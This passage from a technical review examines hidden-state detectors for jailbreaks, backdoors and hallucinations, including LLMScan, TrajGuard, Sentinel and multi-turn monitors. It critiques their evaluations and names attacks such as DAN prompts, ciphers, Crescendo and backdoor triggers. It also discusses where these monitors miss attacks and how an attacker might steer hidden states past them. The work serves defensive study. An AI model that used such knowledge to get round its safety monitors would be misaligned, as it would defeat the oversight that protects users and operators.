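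LLMScan reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all 16 combinations. Its average lead over the fingerprinting detector was 0.16 on Llama 3 8B, 0.09 on Qwen2.5 7B, 0.06 on Gemma 2 9B and 0.03 on Qwen2.5 14B. The lead was largest on harmful requests without a jailbreak, at 0.34 on Llama 3 8B, and smallest on DAN prompts. LLMScan needed a lot of computation, with 65 to 113 runs of the model for each prompt. These runs took 11 to 25 seconds on an older graphics processor, and about 5 seconds for the largest model on a newer one.

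LLMScan's near-perfect results may be less impressive than they seem. With 50 DAN prompts, a 70/30 split leaves about 15 for testing, all built on the same template as the 35 used for training, so a network that had learned to recognise the template would score perfectly. The harmful requests without a template are a better test, and the AUROC on those was still 0.98 or more. Min and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain evidence of harmful content that their own score extracts poorly. This is plausible, but LLMScan doesn't classify the hidden states themselves, so its success could depend on the labels, the interference or both. An ordinary probe trained on the same labels would have distinguished these explanations.

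### Do different attacks appear at different depths?

Min and colleagues use all the layers because they believe different kinds of attack disturb different layers. In their measurements, the anomalies from optimised suffixes and DAN prompts were largest in the first six layers, which they attribute to unusual token patterns. Anomalies from softer role-play peaked slightly later, and those from harmful requests on their own peaked around the middle layers, where the researchers suppose the model processes meaning. They place prompt injections in the middle too.

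They place backdoors towards the end. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model and that a trigger, such as a particular word, activates. Backdoors were the detector's main test, with 56 combinations of model, task and trigger.

The boundaries between these bands are looser than the summary suggests, and the paper calls the evidence preliminary. For text injections, the most affected layer was in the last third of the stack in four of the eight combinations of model and domain, including Qwen2.5 14B with programming questions, where it was the last layer. On Llama 3 8B, the best layer for detecting a backdoor was in the middle third for seven of the 14 backdoors and in the last third for only four. These results support monitoring many layers, since no single layer works everywhere, but they don't support diagnosing an attack from the depth at which it appears.

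### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

A detector can also compare a prompt with known harmful requests, instead of only checking whether it is unusual. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, using a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks. They were particularly concerned about harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about baking a bomb-shaped cake, because many existing detectors flag them.

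The detector first saves the last-token hidden state of every reference prompt at every layer. For a new prompt, it sorts all 1,600 reference prompts at each layer by their distance from the new one, finds the ten nearest harmless ones and averages their ranks:

$$r_\ell = \frac{1}{10} \sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{rank}_\ell(b_j)$$

Here $b_j$ is the $j$-th nearest harmless reference prompt at layer $\ell$. If the ten nearest reference prompts are all harmless, $r_\ell$ is the average of 1 to 10, which is 5.5. If ten malicious prompts are closer than any harmless one, $r_\ell$ is at least 15.5. This gives a sequence of one number per layer.

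An isolation forest then tests whether the sequence is unusual. This standard method builds random decision trees, here 500, from the sequences of harmless prompts. Each tree repeatedly splits the sequences by whether their rank at a random layer is above or below a random cutoff. An unusual sequence ends up alone in its branch after fewer splits than an ordinary one. If harmless prompts nearly always have ranks below 10 at layer 18 and a new prompt has a rank of 60, a single split at that layer may be enough to isolate it. The average number of splits across the trees gives the anomaly score.

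Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to produce a strange sequence because it combines a malicious request with text designed to make the model comply. In their illustration, jailbreaks made with the AutoDAN attack lie closer to malicious prompts around layers 16 to 20 and move towards harmless ones after about layer 22.

Despite its name, the detector is a nonlinear, multi-layer static detector and doesn't measure this drift. Each rank depends on the hidden state's position at one layer, and the isolation forest treats the ranks as an unordered set of features. It can use the fact that a prompt was near malicious examples at layer 18 and near harmless ones at layer 25, but not the order in which this happened. Shuffling the layers in the same way for every sequence would leave its performance unchanged on average.

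Using ranks instead of raw distances prevents any layer from dominating because of its scale. Hidden states grow with depth, but multiplying all the distances at a layer by the same factor leaves their ranks unchanged. A few very large entries in the hidden states can still determine which reference prompts are nearest.

### Results on ten attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested the detector on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, with 500 jailbreaks and 500 harmless prompts for each attack. The ten attacks included optimised suffixes, prompts that another language model refined by trial and error, persuasive appeals, and translation into Zulu.

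The detector's mean AUROC was 0.94, and its average for each model ranged only from 0.92 to 0.95. It did best on AutoDAN against Mistral 7B (0.99) and worst on SAA, an attack that combines hand-written templates with random search, against Vicuna 7B (0.84). Of the eight detectors compared, it had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. The strongest alternative, SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge the prompt, averaged about 0.85.

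The consistency is the most impressive part of this result, since the detector wasn't trained on any examples of jailbreaks. Its detection rate for optimised-suffix attacks fell from 93% at a 5% false-positive rate to 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. HiddenDetect, which compares hidden states with a fixed direction associated with refusal, caught 83%, 52% and 3% at the same rates. Detection fell but did not collapse when Zhang and colleagues designed attacks to evade their detector.

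HSF, a competing detector, is a small neural network that takes the final layer's hidden state as input. Its AUROC on SAA against Llama 3 8B was 0.002, far worse than guessing, and reversing its scores would have given 0.998. The hidden state therefore separated the two groups almost perfectly, but the classifier had learned a rule that ranked them in the wrong order for this attack. Outperforming such a classifier shows better generalisation, but gives little evidence about whether a single position lacks the information needed for detection.

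Zhang and colleagues also found that, on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the second half of the layers worked better than the first, and all the layers together worked best. In the fingerprinting tests, by contrast, jailbreaks caused the largest anomalies in the first few layers. These findings can both be true because the fingerprinting tests measure departure from normal, while Zhang and colleagues' detector measures resemblance to a malicious request. Strange wording may show up in early layers, and similarity to a known harmful request in later ones.

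### Alarming words and shared sources

Zhang and colleagues report that their detector rarely flags harmless prompts that contain alarming words. They took these prompts from OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. With 5% false positives on ordinary prompts, the detector caught 95% of optimised-suffix jailbreaks on Llama 2 7B and flagged only 2% of the OR-Bench prompts. SelfDefend flagged 55% of the OR-Bench prompts and HSF flagged 32%. The other detectors flagged between 3% and 12%, though most also caught fewer jailbreaks.

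Oddly, the detector raised fewer false alarms on alarming prompts than on ordinary ones. This may be because 200 of the 800 harmless prompts in the reference bank come from OR-Bench, as the alarming test prompts do. The paper states that the bank and the test prompts come from different datasets, but its own description of the experiments contradicts this. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, also supplied both 100 malicious reference prompts and the requests behind the jailbreaks. The ordinary prompts in the alarming-word test came from a dataset that supplied 300 of the reference prompts.

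The same prompts are unlikely to have appeared twice, because OR-Bench contains 80,000 and a random sample of 200 would rarely overlap with another. But prompts from one benchmark share a style, which a detector that looks for near neighbours can exploit. Zhang and colleagues tried adding OR-Bench prompts to the training data of the other detectors, which is a fair response. False alarms on prompts with alarming words fell for all seven, in SelfDefend's case from 55% to 26%. However, six of the seven also caught fewer jailbreaks, and none matched the new detector overall.

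In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the bank for Llama 2 7B, each time with one source of harmless prompts and one of malicious prompts, and never with OR-Bench. The mean AUROC fell to 0.88, from about 0.94 with the usual mixture. The fall could be due to the loss of OR-Bench or of variety. AdvBench seems to matter less, since banks that used it averaged 0.885 and banks that used SafeRLHF instead averaged 0.884. The main comparison also took its ordinary harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which was not in the bank. Shared sources therefore make the 2% false-positive rate on harmless prompts with alarming words more doubtful than the general ability to detect jailbreaks.

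Zhang and colleagues also left out harmless prompts containing alarming words if the model refused them. They reason that no detector based on the model's internals could recognise such a prompt as harmless, because the model treats it as harmful. A false alarm does little extra harm if the model would refuse anyway. But the exclusion removes the hardest cases for detectors that use hidden states, which makes the comparison with SelfDefend less fair, since SelfDefend judges only the text.

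The detector is also more sensitive to its design than the paper suggests. Replacing the isolation forest with a one-class support vector machine, another standard anomaly detector, reduced the average AUROC on three attacks from 0.94 to 0.88, and using principal component analysis instead reduced it to 0.81. Doubling the bank to 1,600 prompts of each kind reduced it from 0.94 to 0.91. The chosen settings scored best in these comparisons, which measured performance on jailbreaks. If Zhang and colleagues used these results to choose the settings, the detector benefited indirectly from examples of attacks, even though it never trained on any.

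As with the fingerprinting detector, the main tests contain no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that sarcasm and role-play may still cause false alarms.

### Sentinel

Liu, He and colleagues, a different team from the one behind TrajGuard, presented a detector called Sentinel at USENIX Security 2026. Their paper, *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition*, traces safety-related features through the layers to study attacks and to decide which layers to monitor. The finished detector does not model these layer-wise trajectories, although they say it does.

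To choose the layers, Liu and colleagues train a small neural probe at each one. They then rewrite harmful prompts in 16 ways, for example by adding a statement that the content is fictional, and record how often each probe still detects the harm. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes in the early layers still caught harmful prompts that began with such a statement, while probes in the later layers often missed them. Statements at the end of the prompt mostly disrupted probes in the middle layers. The method keeps layers whose probes work well but fail on different rewrites. In Llama 3.1 8B, these are layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20.

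Sentinel joins the last-token hidden states from those layers into one vector and classifies it with a small neural network. It is a multi-layer static probe and computes no displacements. The paper's "drift" is the difference between an original prompt and its rewritten version at the same layer, not movement from one layer to the next.

The training data limit what the results can show. The 1,000 harmful examples are sexually explicit image descriptions, and the 1,000 harmless ones are short, cheerful descriptions of home life that a language model wrote. Sentinel still flagged 91% of 5,000 jailbreak prompts. Three other detectors that use model internals scored between 67% and 72% on the same prompts. On a mix of toxic and neutral text, Sentinel's accuracy was about 84% for all six models tested.

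The second figure is no better than Sentinel would get by flagging everything. With Qwen3 4B, Sentinel flagged 99.96% of the harmful text, and about 84% of its alarms were correct. These numbers imply that about 84% of the set was harmful and that Sentinel flagged nearly the whole set, including the harmless text. The AUROC on this set was only 0.60 to 0.78 across the models. Sentinel may have learned that anything unlike a cosy domestic scene is harmful, which would also explain why it flags so many jailbreaks. The jailbreak set can't rule this out because, as the paper describes it, the set contains no harmless prompts.

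### The missing comparison with a plain probe

Neither Min and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their detector with a multi-layer linear probe trained on the same prompts. The gains could therefore come from monitoring more layers or from better scaling, rather than from movement or neighbourhood ranks.

In the fingerprinting paper's backdoor tests, Min and colleagues compared the full detector, which uses the displacement at every layer, with a version that used only one layer near the end of the model. On Qwen2.5 7B, triggers escaped detection and succeeded 14.2% of the time with one layer and 0.9% with all of them. On Gemma 2 9B the single layer did slightly better, at 0.1% against 0.7%, and on the other two models the results were close. Both versions measure displacement, so the large gain on Qwen2.5 7B came from covering more layers.

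Labeled examples also improved detection. On Llama 3 8B, a small neural network trained on the layer scores of known backdoors missed 5.6% of triggered prompts on average, compared with 9.4% for the unsupervised score.

The paper comes closest to testing movement when it compares 16 signals for detecting backdoors on Llama 3 8B. Displacement gave the best average separation. The alternatives it names include the length of the hidden state, the cosine similarity between states and the uncertainty of attention, but not the most relevant control, the static version of the same score, which scales the hidden states themselves.

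The missing experiment would be even easier to run for Manifold Trajectory Kinetics. Several of the methods it is compared with are static, but they use a single layer or a fixed refusal direction. The reference bank already contains 800 prompts labelled harmless and 800 labelled malicious, with their hidden states saved at every layer. Training a logistic regression probe on those states would require no more data, and would show whether the ranks add any information beyond what the probe can learn from the same examples.

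## Detecting jailbreaks as the prompt is read and the answer is written

A model computes hidden states for every token it reads or writes, so a monitor can look for a jailbreak along the token-wise trajectory through the prompt and into the answer, rather than only at the prompt's last token. This gives the monitor more evidence but also adds a source of error, because a longer text has a longer path regardless of its content.

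### Uncertainty partway through the network

*What Intermediate Layers Know* tracks how uncertain a model is about the next token as it reads a prompt. A model normally converts only its last layer's hidden states into next-token probabilities. The researchers applied the same conversion to hidden states from earlier layers, a shortcut known as the logit lens, and computed the entropy of the resulting probabilities:

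$$H_t^{(\ell)} = -\sum_v p_t^{(\ell)}(v) \log p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$$

Here $p_t^{(\ell)}(v)$ is the probability that token $v$ comes next, calculated from the hidden state of token $t$ at layer $\ell$. The entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The entropies along the prompt form one curve for each layer.

Trend features of this curve depend on the order of the tokens, unlike static features such as its average and maximum. Monotonicity is the share of steps that go in a chosen direction. Kendall's τ uses every pair of tokens, not just neighbours. It is the share of pairs in which entropy rises minus the share in which it falls. Suppose the entropies are 5, 4, 4.5 and 3. Two of the three steps go down, so downward monotonicity is 0.67. Entropy falls in five of the six pairs and rises in one, so τ is −0.67. Reversing the order changes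 τ to +0.67 but leaves the average at 4.1.

The researchers tested three models, pairing each of three sets of harmful prompts with each of two sets of ordinary harmless ones. The table gives the average AUROC over the six pairings at a layer about 69% of the way up and at the last layer.

| Feature | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 0.94, then 0.87 | 0.94, then 0.93 | 0.76, then 0.66 |
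| Kendall's τ | 0.80, then 0.72 | 0.75, then 0.75 | 0.80, then 0.55 |
| Average entropy | 0.66, then 0.91 | 0.86, then 0.92 | 0.66, then 0.64 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.71, then 0.58 | 0.67, then 0.65 | 0.84, then 0.84 |

These figures apparently use whichever direction better separates each pair of datasets, which makes weak features look stronger than they are. With the direction fixed in advance, τ at Gemma's last layer scored 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

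The researchers conclude that the evidence lies in the trend of the entropy rather than its level, and mostly in the intermediate layers. They suggest that averages do worse because the overall level of entropy depends on each model's vocabulary and training, and that the last layer reorganises the hidden states to produce output. Their figures only partly support this. Trends beat averages at the 69% layer on Llama, but average entropy does very well at the last layer on both Llama and Qwen3. On Gemma, maximum entropy beats all the trend features, and on Llama it reaches 0.93 at the first layer, almost as good as the best trend.

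The direction of the trend also differs between models. Entropy fell on harmful prompts in Llama and Qwen3 but rose in Gemma, so a new model would need labelled examples to show which direction indicates a harmful prompt.

It's also doubtful that the study is about jailbreaks. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, which mostly contain plain harmful requests without any trick. The researchers did not check whether the models complied, and the Llama and Gemma versions they used had no safety training to get past.

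One test replaced the ordinary harmless prompts with those from JailbreakBench, which resemble harmful requests in topic and wording. The average AUROC of monotonicity fell to 0.35 on Llama and Qwen3 and 0.44 on Gemma. These values are below 0.5, so monotonicity tended to rate the harmless prompts as more attack-like than the actual attacks. On Llama, the AUROC against StrongREJECT was 0.09. A harmless prompt asking how to dispose of hazardous medical waste had a τ of −0.67. The researchers accept that their signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether it is harmful.

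Prompt length could explain part of this. If entropy tends to fall over the first few tokens of any text as context accumulates, a one-sentence request will show a steadier fall than a long one. The researchers acknowledge that prompt length affects entropy, but they did not test prompts of equal length. They also did not compare their features with a probe on the same hidden states.

### What a last-token probe misses

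A jailbreak often surrounds a harmful request with other text, so by the last token the hidden state may no longer resemble that of a plain harmful request. Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, studied this problem using a published probe for Llama 3.1 8B and similar probes for Mistral 7B and OLMo 3 7B. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless prompts and used only the hidden state at the last token.

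The probes caught about 95% of new harmful requests. Doda then put the same requests into jailbreak templates to make 900 prompts, and the probes missed 250 of them on Llama, 118 on Mistral and 328 on OLMo. Lowering the threshold would not have been a good solution, because the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of the prompts in XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous. Widening the probe's internal layer from 64 to 1,024 dimensions helped a little on Llama, barely on Mistral and not at all on OLMo.

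Doda then ran the same probes at every token of the missed jailbreaks. Doda could locate the original request inside the template in 87 of the Llama prompts, 65 of the Mistral prompts and 127 of the OLMo prompts. In all of these, the probe fired somewhere in the request. On Llama, its highest score within the request averaged 0.998, compared with 0.174 at the last token.

This is only weak evidence that the probe detected the harm and then stopped detecting it. When each prompt was judged by its highest score at any token, the probe flagged every jailbreak but also every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998. A probe trained on last tokens evidently gives high scores to many kinds of tokens in the middle of a text, even when the text is harmless.

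To make better use of the earlier tokens, Doda fitted hidden Markov models, which have nothing to do with hidden states despite the name. A hidden Markov model treats a sequence as passing through a few unobserved regimes. Each regime has its own typical values and its own chance of giving way to another. Doda compressed every token's hidden state to 64 numbers using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variation. One two-regime model then learned from harmful prompts and another from harmless ones. A new prompt's score measures how much better the harmful model explains its path:

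$$s = \frac{\log P_H(z_1, \dots, z_T) - \log P_B(z_1, \dots, z_T)}{T}$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_T$ are the compressed hidden states for the $T$ tokens of the user's text, and $P_H$ and $P_B$ are their likelihoods under the harmful and harmless models. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts, not jailbreaks.

| Model | Jailbreaks caught: probe, Markov | Missed jailbreaks recovered | XSTest prompts flagged: probe, Markov |
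|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72%, 98% | 236 of 250 | 23%, 9.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 87%, 97% | 106 of 118 | 32.5%, 15% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 64%, 97% | 310 of 328 | 36%, 6% |

The Markov model catches more jailbreaks than the last-token probe, with fewer false alarms, but Doda presents it as a way to diagnose the probe's failures, not as a detector to deploy.

The Markov models also differ from the probe in several ways. They receive every token of the user's text, while the probe receives only the last one, and they use a different set of 64 directions. Doda measured how much of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts each set captured at the last token. The probe's directions captured only 2% to 4% of that difference's squared length, while the Markov models' directions captured 12% to 34%. A better probe might therefore have detected some of the recovered jailbreaks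 at the last token.

The order of the tokens probably contributes little to the score, because it matters only through the probabilities of moving between regimes. The log-likelihood falls by 2.2 if a change of regime has a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.9, but by 8 if all 64 numbers for a token move half a standard deviation from their regime's average. The score is therefore likely to behave much like an average of position scores over the prompt. Doda compared the score with the last token and with the maximum, but not with an average or with the same tokens in shuffled order.

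Like the tests of the layer-wise detectors, these tests included no harmless requests inside jailbreak templates. The templates also make prompts longer, while XSTest prompts are short questions. Within XSTest, longer prompts tended to score higher, with rank correlations of about 0.3 on Llama and Mistral and 0.48 on OLMo. Doda leaves length-controlled jailbreaks to future work.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) compares a sequential detector, which reads a prompt one token at a time and keeps a running summary, with logistic regression on the average of the same token vectors. The logistic regression matched or beat the sequential detector on every detection measure, with an AUROC of 1.0 on three benchmarks. However, the vectors came from the lookup table of a small model, before any layer had processed them. If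 the words alone perfectly separate jailbreaks from other prompts, the test is too easy to show whether order helps on harder prompts.

### How TrajGuard follows the answer

TrajGuard, from Liu and colleagues, starts when the model begins to answer. They reason that a jailbreak can disguise its purpose in the prompt, but the model has to produce the harmful content to fulfil the request. On average, the hidden states of successful jailbreaks started among those of harmless prompts and moved towards the malicious region as the answer grew. They crossed the alarm threshold almost at once in Vicuna 7B, and after more than 37 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

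The detector works as follows:

1. At eight layers, it takes the difference between each new token's Mahalanobis distances to the benign and malicious reference regions described earlier. It first averages the hidden state with those of the two tokens before it and compresses the result to 64 dimensions.
2. It averages these scores over an eight-token window and over the layers, then applies exponential smoothing with a weight of 20% on the new value.
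3. If the smoothed score reaches a threshold for three tokens in a row, generation pauses. The threshold is the 99.5th percentile of scores on benign validation data.
4. A language model reads the prompt and the partial answer and labels them safe or unsafe. If they are unsafe, the system stops the answer. If they are safe, it resets the score to zero and generation continues.

In the main tests, the judge in the last step is the monitored model itself, with instructions for acting as a referee.

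Smoothing delays the alarm. If we ignore the eight-token window, a score that jumps from zero to twice the threshold and stays there raises an alarm on the sixth token, while one that settles 10% above the threshold takes 13 tokens. The time to detection therefore includes both the time harmful content takes to appear and the time the detector takes to react.

Liu and colleagues call the method training-free, meaning that it trains no neural network. But it does learn from 18,000 labelled instructions, and its score is closely related to a static probe's. Suppose both groups had the same covariance $\Sigma$, and the detector used squared distances. The terms that are quadratic in $h$ would then cancel:

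$$D_{\text{benign}}^2(h) - D_{\text{harmful}}^2(h) = 2(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + c$$

Here $c$ is a constant. This is a linear probe with weights $w = 2\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{benign}})$, known as linear discriminant analysis. TrajGuard estimates a separate covariance for each group and its implementation uses unsquared distances, so its boundary is curved, but it still measures smoothed position rather than speed.

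### Tests against twelve attacks

Liu and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and applied 12 attacks to them, including optimised suffixes, role-play, ciphers and translation. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o, an outside grader, gave the answer the top harmfulness score of 5. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Defence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
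|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 57% | 75% | 75% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20% | 21% | 26% | 24% |
| Self-Guard | 18% | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Goal Prioritization | 7% | 24% | 44% | 23% |
| Qwen3Guard | 7% | 8% | 9% | 8% |
| TrajGuard | 2% | 4% | 10% | 5% |

Averaged over the four models, TrajGuard cut the attack success rate from 65% to 5%, preventing about 92% of the attacks that would have succeeded. Liu and colleagues summarise this as a 95% defence rate, which also counts attacks that would have failed without TrajGuard. TrajGuard had the lowest average success rate on three of the models, while Qwen3Guard did slightly better on Mistral.

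Liu and colleagues also tested the much larger Qwen3 32B, where jailbreaks had an average success rate of 5% with TrajGuard. (They write 0.05% in the text, but their table reports fractions, so 0.05 means 5%.) They don't report the rate without a defense for that model, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

TrajGuard's results are weaker than its average on cipher attacks, in which the user writes the request in code. Liu and colleagues argue that the model must decode the request internally to answer it, which exposes the meaning in its hidden states. TrajGuard reduced the average success rate of these attacks from only 29% to 14%. On each of the two Llama models, it prevented just six successes out of 100 attempts.

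Liu and colleagues then replaced the judge with a version of Qwen3Guard trained on other examples of ciphers and DeepInception, an attack built on nested fictional scenes. Success rates fell from 10–19% to 4–10% for ciphers, and from 6–19% to 0–6% for DeepInception. The hidden-state monitor had not changed, so it must have already flagged the additional attacks that the new judge stopped, but the original judge had let them through.

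Detection took an average of 18 to 33 tokens for seven of the attacks, 45 to 65 for four, and 86 for DeepInception. Liu and colleagues limited answers to a fixed length (their example is 128 tokens), so the tests provide little evidence about attacks that begin with a long harmless introduction.

An early alarm from the hidden states may also reflect something already visible in the text. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a survival guide in a science fiction story but tells the model to begin by announcing a tutorial on manipulating people. The alarm comes after the sixteenth token, when the model has just repeated most of that announcement. By then, a filter reading the answer could have caught the announcement, which was also in the prompt.

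### What the trajectory contributes

TrajGuard combines hidden-state monitoring with a second reading of the text, so its success could come from either part. Liu and colleagues removed each part in turn on Vicuna 7B and measured the effect on harmless prompts.

| Version | Added false positives | Added delay per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state monitoring alone | 18.4% | 0.8 ms |
| Judge alone, every 40 tokens | 1.0% | 750 ms |
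| Full system | 1.0% | 190 ms |

The low false-positive rate therefore comes from the judge. The only demonstrated benefit of the trajectory is that using it to decide when to call the judge cuts the added delay by three quarters. Liu and colleagues do not report attack success rates for the reduced versions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the judge alone would have stopped as many attacks.

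How often the system calls the judge also indicates how well the hidden-state score works on its own. The system called the judge 0.06 times per ordinary instruction and 0.47 times per XSTest question, although the threshold was meant to keep false positives at or below 0.5%. One likely reason the rates are higher is that the threshold applies to individual scores, and a long answer produces many scores that could exceed it.

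Liu and colleagues also varied the smoothing on Vicuna, which is the closest they came to testing whether using a sequence of tokens helps. Lengthening the window from 4 to 12 tokens reduced the attack success rate from 7% to 3% and the added false-positive rate from 2.4% to 1.3%, so combining evidence from neighbouring tokens evidently helps. Changing how many consecutive scores had to exceed the threshold mostly traded one kind of error for the other. Requiring one instead of three lowered attack success from 5% to 2% but raised the added false-positive rate from 1.5% to 8.9%. Neither experiment compares detection from the hidden states' position with detection from their motion.

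The choice of competitors leaves the same gap. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard are language models that classify text. In this comparison they received only the prompt, while TrajGuard's judge also received part of the answer. Self-Guard trains a model to review its own answers, and Goal Prioritization uses instructions that put safety first. None of the four is a linear probe on hidden states, so TrajGuard's advantage could come simply from monitoring the answer.

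Trained detectors already monitored answers as the model wrote them. *NExT-Guard* (2026) lists several, including SCM, which typically uses lightweight probes on hidden states. Another, *Kelp* (2025), reuses the model's hidden states at each step and adds less than 2% to generation time. Its F1 score on unfinished answers was between 0.80 and 0.92 on four benchmarks. F1 combines the share of harmful answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Kelp did about as well on partial answers as on complete ones.

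A fair test would train a linear probe on TrajGuard's 18,000 instructions and apply it to the same eight layers, with the same smoothing and judge. If the probe performed as well, there would be no reason to prefer the distances. The result would still apply only to attackers unaware of the detector, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access might steer the hidden states to evade it.

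### Paths over a whole conversation

Some attacks spread a request over several messages, none of which looks dangerous alone. In Crescendo, for example, the attacker starts with background questions, then builds on each answer with a slightly bolder request. One could treat the whole conversation as a path with one step per message.

*PsychoPass* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) studied 7,525 Crescendo attacks against four models. It converted each message into a vector using separate text encoders, not the models' hidden states, and measured the path these vectors formed over each conversation, including its length, directness and average speed. A classifier using these features distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99.

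Nearly all of this separation came from conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the eight-turn limit, while successful ones took 3.3 turns on average, and a path with more steps is usually longer. When Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut them all to six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Using a simple statistical model, they estimate that conversation length accounted for about 95% of the separation, measured in squared units.

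The remainder does seem to be a weak early signal. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was still 0.61. Llama Guard 4, a text classifier, scored 0.57 on six turns and 0.49 on four. But the study contains no harmless conversations, so it tests how well one can predict which attacks will succeed, not how well one can recognise an attack under way. An encoder based on word counts also did at least as well as a large neural one, so much of the signal may come from vocabulary.

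Studies of the models' own hidden states disagree about what happens as a conversation proceeds. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found that harmfulness became easier to detect in later turns, especially in Crescendo and a similar attack, ActorAttack. Detection was best with the full conversation history and generally worse when the researchers removed the history or put the conversation into one message. They suggest that later turns may simply contain more explicit requests.

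*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025), by contrast, found that earlier Crescendo turns moved the hidden states towards the benign region, and that the same final request looked more harmful without them. The results may differ because this study mapped hidden states using single-turn prompts, whereas the later study also derived its harmful directions from multi-turn attacks. If so, a monitor trained on isolated prompts could rate a conversation as less harmful as an attack progresses, even though the hidden states contain evidence that a different monitor could use.

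Both studies measure position at successive turns. *NeuroFilter* (2026), a guardrail meant to stop AI agents from leaking private information, measures movement. Its "activation velocity" is the change in the hidden state when the model processes the conversation with one more turn included:

$$v_t = \frac{a(p_{1:t}) - a(p_{1:t-1})}{\Delta t}$$

Here $a(p_{1:t})$ is the hidden state at a fixed layer and token position after $t$ turns. Each velocity is a true displacement, so a linear probe given the hidden states from every turn can match any linear classifier of the velocities, as with displacements between layers.

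Any of these monitors needs a rule for when to end a conversation. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) provide one in *Conf-Guard* that works with any running score, although they built their own scores from text classifiers. They collect malicious conversations, mark where the first unsafe answer occurs in each, and choose the least strict threshold that stops enough of them in time. With 99 conversations and a target of 95%, the threshold must stop at least 95 in time. It then has at least a 95% chance of stopping a new attack in time, provided the attack comes from the same source as those used to set the threshold. Ending every conversation immediately would also satisfy this guarantee, so the number of harmless conversations allowed to continue depends on the quality of the score.

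## Detecting hallucinations from changes across layers and tokens

Unlike a jailbreak, a hallucination can follow an ordinary question, so a detector usually has to look at how the model processes the answer. Some researchers examine what each layer adds to the hidden states, and others examine the path the hidden states take from the first word of the answer to the last. Their detectors beat static probes in most published comparisons, but the probes never received the same layers and tokens.

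### Measuring what each layer adds

Attention supplies one part of a layer's update. The small network after it, known as the feed-forward network, supplies the other, and seems to contribute facts stored in the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, try to detect hallucinations from the balance between the two. (They are not the team behind Manifold Trajectory Kinetics.) They don't simply compare the sizes of the two parts, because the feed-forward network works on attention's output and may only reinforce it. Instead, they measure whether the update points towards the tokens with the most attention:

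$$p_{ij} = \frac{(h_i^{\ell} - h_i^{\ell-1}) \cdot h_j^{\ell}}{\lVert h_i^{\ell} \rVert}, \qquad \text{ICR}_i^{\ell} = \text{JS}\big(\text{softmax}(p_i),\ a_i\big)$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i$ is the list of attention weights from token $i$ to the tokens in its context. The softmax function turns the values $p_{ij}$ into positive fractions that add up to 1, so that the Jensen–Shannon divergence can compare them with the attention weights. The calculation uses only the 20 tokens with the most attention.

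Suppose three context tokens have attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the update's fractions are the same, the score is 0. If they are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the score is 0.37. Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drove the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward network did. This interpretation is plausible but indirect, because attention transforms the vectors it copies, so an update that came entirely from attention need not point towards the hidden states of the attended tokens.

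The paper describes $p_{ij}$ as the length of the update's projection onto $h_j$, which requires dividing by the length of $h_j$, but the printed formula divides by the length of $h_i$. The printed version therefore favours tokens with long hidden states, including any with massive activations.

Averaging the scores over the answer's tokens gives one number per layer. A neural network with fewer than 16,000 weights then classifies this list. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 80% of 10,000 examples from each of four question-answering datasets and tested it on the rest. The strongest competing detector was usually SAPLMA, a static detector from 2023 that uses a small neural network to classify hidden states from chosen layers. The table gives the AUROC of SAPLMA, then of ICR Probe.

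| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81, 0.84 | 0.72, 0.81 | 0.82, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.69, 0.75 | 0.78, 0.79 | 0.82, 0.77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.71, 0.76 | 0.77, 0.80 | 0.77, 0.73 |

ICR Probe beat SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 comparisons, with an average lead of 0.025 across all 12. On the 3B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5, it won every comparison, by an average of nearly 0.04.

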